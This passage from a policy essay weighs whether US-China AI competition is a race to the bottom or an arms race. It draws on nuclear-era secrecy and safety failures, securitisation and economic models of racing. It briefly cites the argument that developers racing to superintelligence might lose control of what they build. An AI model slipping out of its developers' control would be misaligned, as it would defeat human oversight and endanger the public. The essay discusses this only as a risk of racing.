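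Several cases count against this version. California is home to OpenAI and Anthropic, yet it passed the first American law on frontier models. China's political tests burden its own developers. American chip controls cost Nvidia about $8 billion in sales in a single quarter of 2025, according to a report Abiri cites. Supporters of the theory could reply that the controls hurt China more, but that would explain the policy by relative gains rather than competition for companies.

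Alternatively, governments may be deregulating for domestic reasons and using foreign rivalry as an excuse, rather than racing each other. If so, loosening should follow elections and lobbying more closely than rivals' actions, and it should extend to rules unrelated to the rivalry. Much of the loosening by the US federal government seems to fit this explanation. Republicans promised to revoke Biden's order before they took office, and the later decisions on unintended discrimination and fake reviews had little bearing on competition with China.

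This explanation works less well outside Washington. Britain's government had itself planned an AI bill, and its fear of losing American investment seems to have been real. The explanation also cannot account for the chip controls, which the Biden administration introduced while it was adding safety rules. It does not fit the order on testing either, because an administration looking only for an excuse could have cited China without signing the order.

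The use of rivalry as an excuse still explains the federal retreat of 2025 better than a race to the bottom does. The new Congress will provide a test, because the Democrats won the midterm elections while the rivalry with China continued. If rivalry was mainly an excuse, federal safety rules should now be noticeably easier to pass. If members of both parties still refuse to burden American developers unless China does the same, the fear of falling behind will deserve more of the blame.

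## Does the pattern fit an arms race?

The chip controls seem to fit an arms race better than a race to the bottom. But in a strict arms race, rivals compete to build up weapons, and refusing to sell chips doesn't add to a country's own arsenal. The nuclear arms race between the United States and the Soviet Union provides a longer record of how such rivalry affects secrecy and safety.

### Three definitions

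In *Arms Races*, Huntington (1958) defined an arms race as a "progressive, competitive peacetime increase in armaments" by two states or coalitions with conflicting purposes or mutual fears. Each side has to be responding to the other. Huntington did not count the growth of the United States Navy in the 1880s and 1890s as part of a race because it apparently had nothing to do with other countries' actions.

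The strategist Colin Gray proposed four conditions in 1971, which Koh (2016), in *An Arms Race in Southeast Asia?*, lists:

- Two or more parties are conscious of their antagonism.
- They structure their armed forces with the other side's forces in mind.
- They compete in the quantity or quality of their troops and weapons.
- Quantity or quality increases rapidly.

Michael Wallace's 1979 definition is easier to test because it uses budgets. It requires "simultaneous abnormal rates of growth" in the military spending of at least two countries, caused by the competition itself and not by domestic factors. Scharre (2021) gives Wallace's thresholds in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*. Military spending normally grows 4% to 5% a year after inflation, but in an arms race it grows more than 10% and sometimes as much as 25%.

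### AI against the conditions

| Condition | Does US-China competition in AI meet it? |
|---|---|
| Named rivals | Yes |
| Military purpose | Partly, because most AI is civilian |
| Action and reaction | Clearly in trade controls, less clearly in weapons |
| Unusual pace | Yes for the technology, doubtful for military spending |

The US and Chinese governments regard each other as rivals, though they may not be competing for the same thing. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes President Trump's slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" but argues that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence.

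The military purpose is harder to establish. Scharre compares AI to electricity or the internal combustion engine, which strengthened armies mostly by strengthening economies. American officials justify the chip controls by citing the chips' military value, but the same chips also run online shops, and the November 2026 rule exempts recommendation systems for that reason. If every technology that makes a country richer counted as a weapon, all industrial policy would be part of an arms race.

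Scharre cites an estimate that the Pentagon spent $5 billion on AI research and development in fiscal year 2020, about 0.7% of its budget. That figure is too old to settle the question today. For fiscal year 2026, the White House requested $1.01 trillion for defence, about 13% more than the year before. After inflation, that increase is close to Wallace's threshold. China announced defence budget increases of 7.2% each year from 2023 to 2025, which is above normal growth but below the threshold, although many outsiders think its true spending is higher. Both countries' defence budgets also cover ships, salaries and much else unrelated to AI.

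Rapid technical change makes the pace especially hard to interpret. According to Andrew Tan's account of the political scientist Barry Buzan, extracted in Perlego's *The Arms Race*, states modernise their forces even without a particular rival because they fear falling behind. When technology advances quickly, this routine replacement looks much like racing. An army that buys AI-guided drones in 2026 may be responding to a rival's drones or buying what is now on sale.

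*Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) addresses this question by distinguishing reciprocal competition from "parallel modernization". Rivals can be reacting to each other without responding quickly to each new weapon. Gray (1982), in *Understanding the Arms Race*, observed that Soviet planners followed five-year cycles and reacted more to the overall level of American defence effort than to individual weapons. Researchers looking for a Chinese response to each American AI programme could therefore miss an arms race.

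The two governments have so far reacted to each other most clearly in trade. On 2 December 2024 the United States extended its export controls to high-bandwidth memory, and the next day China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. Each government was restricting the other's supplies rather than adding to its own weapons.

### Economic denial

Export controls of this kind are better described as economic denial, which means keeping useful goods from a rival. Denial does not require an arms race. The American chip rules also cover Haiti and Somalia, which are not seen as competing with the United States in AI. Countries in an arms race may also keep trading with each other. Britain and Germany were among each other's largest trading partners during their naval race from 1898 to 1912, which is one of the 13 past arms races on Huntington's list.

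During the Cold War, an arms race and export controls went together. From 1949, the United States and its allies used a committee called CoCom to coordinate limits on selling computers as well as weapons to the Soviet bloc. They dissolved the committee in March 1994, more than two years after the Soviet Union broke up.

For a state in an arms race, denying technology to a rival can be cheaper than building more weapons. The chip controls are therefore compatible with an arms race, but they don't prove there is one, because a government that cared about its relative position without racing would impose them too. The sale of H200 chips to China in return for a quarter of the revenue is harder to reconcile with an arms race, unless officials believe that Chinese dependence on American chips is worth more than the computing power China gains.

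### What the nuclear race did to secrecy and safety

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 set extremely strict security rules. Information about making atomic weapons or nuclear fuel became secret as soon as anyone produced it, even a private scientist with no government contract. Anyone who passed it on intending to harm the United States could face the death penalty. The act also ended most cooperation with Britain, whose scientists had helped build the first bombs. No security rule for AI is this broad, and developers still publish research and sometimes model weights.

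The government protected its uranium miners much less carefully than its secrets. The Atomic Energy Commission, which the act created, bought the ore but held that it had no authority over safety in the mines. Miners breathed radon, a radioactive gas that better ventilation would have reduced. The federal government set no enforceable limit on it until the late 1960s. Federal researchers followed about 3,200 white miners until 1990 and found that 371 had died of lung cancer, when they would have expected 64.

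People living downwind of the test sites were also harmed. The United States exploded about 100 nuclear devices above ground in Nevada between 1951 and 1962, and the commission told nearby residents not to worry about fallout. In 1997 scientists at the National Cancer Institute estimated that radioactive iodine from these tests would eventually cause between 11,300 and 212,000 extra thyroid cancers nationwide, with a central estimate of 49,000. Congress apologised to these residents and to miners in 1990 and set up a compensation programme.

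In the Soviet Union the exposures were often worse. Workers at the Mayak plutonium complex in the Urals received average doses of around one sievert in the worst years, about 20 times the present American annual limit for nuclear workers. From 1949 to 1956 the complex poured radioactive waste into the Techa river, where about 28,000 people lived along the banks. In 1957 a waste tank exploded and contaminated an area where about 270,000 people lived. The government moved about 10,000 of them away and did not publicly acknowledge the accident until 1989.

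Rivalry was only one cause of this. American employers in many industries exposed workers to dust and chemicals in the 1950s, and Congress passed no general workplace safety law until 1970. When government doctors began studying the uranium miners, mining companies gave them access on condition that they did not alarm the men. The companies' motive was commercial and unrelated to Soviet spying.

An experiment at the Hanford plutonium plant in Washington State is much more directly linked to rivalry. In December 1949, a few months after the first Soviet nuclear test, operators deliberately released about 8,000 curies of radioactive iodine so that the Air Force could practise detecting Soviet plutonium production. By comparison, the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island released roughly 20 curies. People near Hanford did not learn of the experiment until 1986.

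The model of relative gains leaves out some of the damage that secrecy did, because it assumes that officials and the public know the benefit of a safety rule, B. At Hanford and along the Techa, security rules kept people from learning that they needed protection, so they could not demand it. The secret American framework for testing AI models carries a similar risk on a smaller scale.

The Atomic Energy Commission also had conflicting duties. It built the bombs and assured the public that testing them was safe. From 1954 it also had to promote and regulate civilian nuclear power. Congress split the commission in 1974 and gave the regulation of power stations to a separate Nuclear Regulatory Commission. CAISI has a milder conflict, since it both tests American models and argues against foreign rules that burden them.

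An international treaty eventually protected people downwind of nuclear tests more than national rules had. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere. The treaty restricted testing by all three but did not obviously put any of them behind the others, so they had little competitive reason to oppose it.

### Locks on the weapons

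The same governments took some nuclear dangers seriously. In late 1960 members of Congress visited NATO bases and found American bombs on allied aircraft with very little to stop an unauthorised launch. In June 1962 President John F. Kennedy ordered locks for the weapons in Europe. These devices, called permissive action links, keep a weapon from arming until someone enters the right code.

American designers also worked to prevent accidental explosions. A 1968 standard allowed at most a one-in-a-million chance that a weapon in an accident, such as a fire or plane crash, would produce a nuclear explosion. The standard was a safety rule because it protected people from their own government's weapons. The locks were mainly a security measure against theft and unauthorised use, though they also protected the public.

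These devices made the American arsenal more dependable, though they did not hold back the Soviet Union. A bomb that goes off by accident destroys the base where it is stored and might start a war. Officials could count this kind of safety as part of military strength, so rivalry could strengthen the argument for it. Ventilating a mine brought no such advantage, and the lung cancers appeared years later among people with little influence in Washington.

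Even so, the armed forces were slow to adopt some safety devices, and until 1990 bombers on alert carried missiles that weapons scientists considered insufficiently safe. The comparison suggests that governments in a rivalry will favor rules that make AI models obey their operators and resist theft, and will care less about rules against models that reject job applicants unfairly. The American tests of 2026, which concentrate on cyberattacks and weapons, are consistent with this.

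### Securitisation and the regulatory security state

Mine ventilation and weapon locks both prevented deaths, but only the locks concerned something officials already regarded as a national security matter. Political scientists use the term securitisation for the process by which an issue gains that status. A politician or official presents the issue as an urgent threat to the survival of something valuable, and the audience accepts exceptional measures in response. This can happen even when the threat is not real, as long as the audience believes in it.

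Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025) examined 25 American texts and statements from government bodies, technical organisations and the press in *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*. They found two ways of presenting AI as a security issue. Threat-based language names an adversary and is used to justify secrecy or unusual powers, while risk-based language describes conditions that could lead to harm and favours precautions within ordinary regulation. They classed President Biden's Executive Order 14110 as mostly risk-based.

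The same concern about a powerful model can therefore lead to different rules. A government that talks about risks may ask every developer to test its models and publish the results, while one that talks about threats is more likely to send a confidential letter, as the Commerce Department did to Anthropic.

Kruck and Weiss use the term "regulatory security state" for a government that pursues security by making rules for private companies instead of using its own forces and agencies. Governments do this partly because the companies own the technology and understand it better. For example, the remote-access rule for chips makes suppliers find out which Chinese companies a foreign data centre serves. Mügge (2023), in *The securitization of the EU's digital tech regulation*, adds that security concerns also shape regulation, entering areas that used to be about product safety or competitiveness,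 and may displace those aims.

This explains the testing institutes' narrower focus better than either kind of race does. A race to the bottom would likely reduce testing of all kinds, and an arms race gives a British institute no particular reason to stop studying discrimination.

Securitisation explains much less about why some rules were dropped. An issue that nobody treats as a threat stays in ordinary politics, where rules on it may pass or fail. American officials withdrew guidance on hiring software, while California passed laws to protect children from chatbots, and neither subject had become a security issue. Explaining the different outcomes still requires looking at party politics, money and public anger.

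Europe is also a poor fit so far. Mügge wrote while the AI Act was still a proposal and thought the struggle over its purpose was undecided. Legislators kept much of the security question out of the final law by exempting AI systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. The later delay to the Act's high-risk rules had more to do with missing standards and competitiveness than with security.

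The reasoning can also be circular. If a researcher calls AI securitised because the government imposed export controls, the researcher cannot then use securitisation to explain those controls. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells partly avoid this problem by coding what people said. A stronger test would use statements made before a decision to predict which rules officials would tighten.

Leicht argued in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy of AI Securitisation* (2025) that securitisation was not inevitable and that many people who predicted it stood to gain from it. Defence contractors wanted contracts, leading laboratories wanted protection from new competitors, and safety advocates hoped that Republicans would regulate a strategic technology more readily than a commercial one. The administration's 2026 testing order partly justified the advocates' hope. Leicht also warned that securitisation would reduce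 public oversight and be irreversible. The secrecy of the testing framework supports the warning about oversight. But the controls on Anthropic's models lasted only 18 days, so officials can reverse at least some measures quickly.

### Does a lead buy time for caution?

Some people who care mainly about safety support security rules because they hope to gain time. A developer that is barely ahead may skip tests for fear of losing its position, while one with a comfortable lead can pause. Chip controls and better protection of model weights lengthen the lead. On this view, the two kinds of rule work together, and a country tightens security now so that it can be careful about safety later.

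*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) contains a formula for how long the leader could pause before the follower caught up:

T = ln(1 + δG/a) ÷ δ

Here G is the initial gap, a is the follower's own research progress, and δ (delta) measures how quickly the leader's knowledge spreads to the follower. In the paper's example, catching up takes 12 months. Reducing either the follower's own research or the speed at which knowledge spreads by 10% adds about 0.6 months. By the same formula, halving either would extend the 12 months to a little over 16. A mild control would therefore delay the follower by a few weeks, and even a severe one by only months.

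Those weeks help only if the leader uses them for safety work. Companies have sometimes done so. Anthropic finished training the first version of its model Claude in 2022 but used it for safety research before releasing it to the public. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it the following March, after months of testing and adjustment.

But the companies' decisions depended on their position relative to other American companies at least as much as on China. Anthropic said it began deploying Claude once the gap between Claude and publicly available models had narrowed. Chip controls don't protect American companies from competition with each other. For a national lead to give them more time for safety, the government would have to slow all the leading American developers together or let them agree to slow down.

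Using the American lead over China to gain time for caution would mean giving up some of that lead, and Washington has done little of this. When President Trump postponed the testing order, he treated the lead as something to protect. The 30-day review he eventually approved is still a small example of a lead that made room for caution, since a president who thought China was ahead might have allowed no review.

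The nuclear record is no more encouraging. The United States had a monopoly on atomic bombs for four years after 1945. It proposed international control of atomic energy in 1946, but the Soviet Union rejected the terms, and meanwhile the Americans tested and built more bombs. Uranium miners were no better protected during the monopoly than after it.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises several economic models that help to explain why a laboratory in the lead finds it hard to slow down. Armstrong and colleagues showed in 2016 that a valuable prize for arriving first can weaken the incentive to be safe. In a model by Fudenberg and Koh, two firms keep racing if the risk of disaster is low and stop if it is high, but hidden capabilities make it harder to hold back. A laboratory that cannot see how far ahead it is will hesitate to pause, even if it has plenty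 of time.

### The dispute over the label

Critics of the phrase "arms race" object that it makes a broad technology look like a contest with one winner. An essay in Lawfare points out that AI competition, unlike a race, has no finish line. It quotes the head of a technology trade group calling the 2025 moratorium on state AI laws "important in the race against China". The Bennett School's *The AI Arms Race and economic security* (2026) argues that the phrase also harms countries other than the two rivals by suggesting that they must choose a side, when they need a secure place in international supply chains.

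Scharre's main worry is that armed forces that believe they are in a race may use AI before testing it properly, which could cause accidents even if no real arms race exists. He gives the example of the V-22 Osprey, an American military aircraft. Under pressure to keep to its schedule, the programme ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous aerodynamic condition. That condition later caused a crash that killed 19 people. The case shows that rushed testing can be deadly, but it is weaker evidence about foreign rivalry because the programme manager blamed a funding deadline.

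Rendall and colleagues think racing to superintelligence would be dangerous even if "arms race" were an accurate label. The United States might lose, fear of losing might lead to war, and developers might lose control of what they had built. Their argument is strongest on loss of control, because that would harm the winner too.

There is also a reasonable case for the term "arms race". Gray suspected in 1982 that it was "mainly metaphor", but he still thought there was one between the superpowers, which watched each other's weapons closely and named each other as their main adversary. Most of that is true of Washington and Beijing today. People who avoid the term altogether may miss how strongly each government's fear of the other affects its rules.

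Sarah Kreps argues that faster competition could be safer. In her paper for *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), she says the most dangerous period is a long one in which neither side knows what the other can do, and that a quicker and more open race would shorten it. Miles Brundage replies in the same collection that speed itself leads companies and governments to cut corners. Kreps's argument also depends heavily on openness, but both governments have been keeping more information secret.

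James Fearon, another contributor, doubts that advanced AI would let a country disarm a nuclear rival, because the defender could use decoys and other countermeasures and the attacker could never rehearse the actual strike. If he is right, winning the AI race would bring less lasting dominance than many officials expect, and a short lead would justify sacrificing less safety.

Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe accept the term "arms race" and argue that such a race can give rivals a reason to cooperate. They propose a "cartel" of leading states and companies that would keep military AI distinguishable from civilian AI, for instance by using separate hardware. Compliance would be hard to check. Governments could detect nuclear explosions in the atmosphere from far away, which made the 1963 test ban treaty easier to trust. But a data centre looks much the same from outside whether it is training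 military or civilian AI, and inspectors inside might also learn commercial and military secrets.
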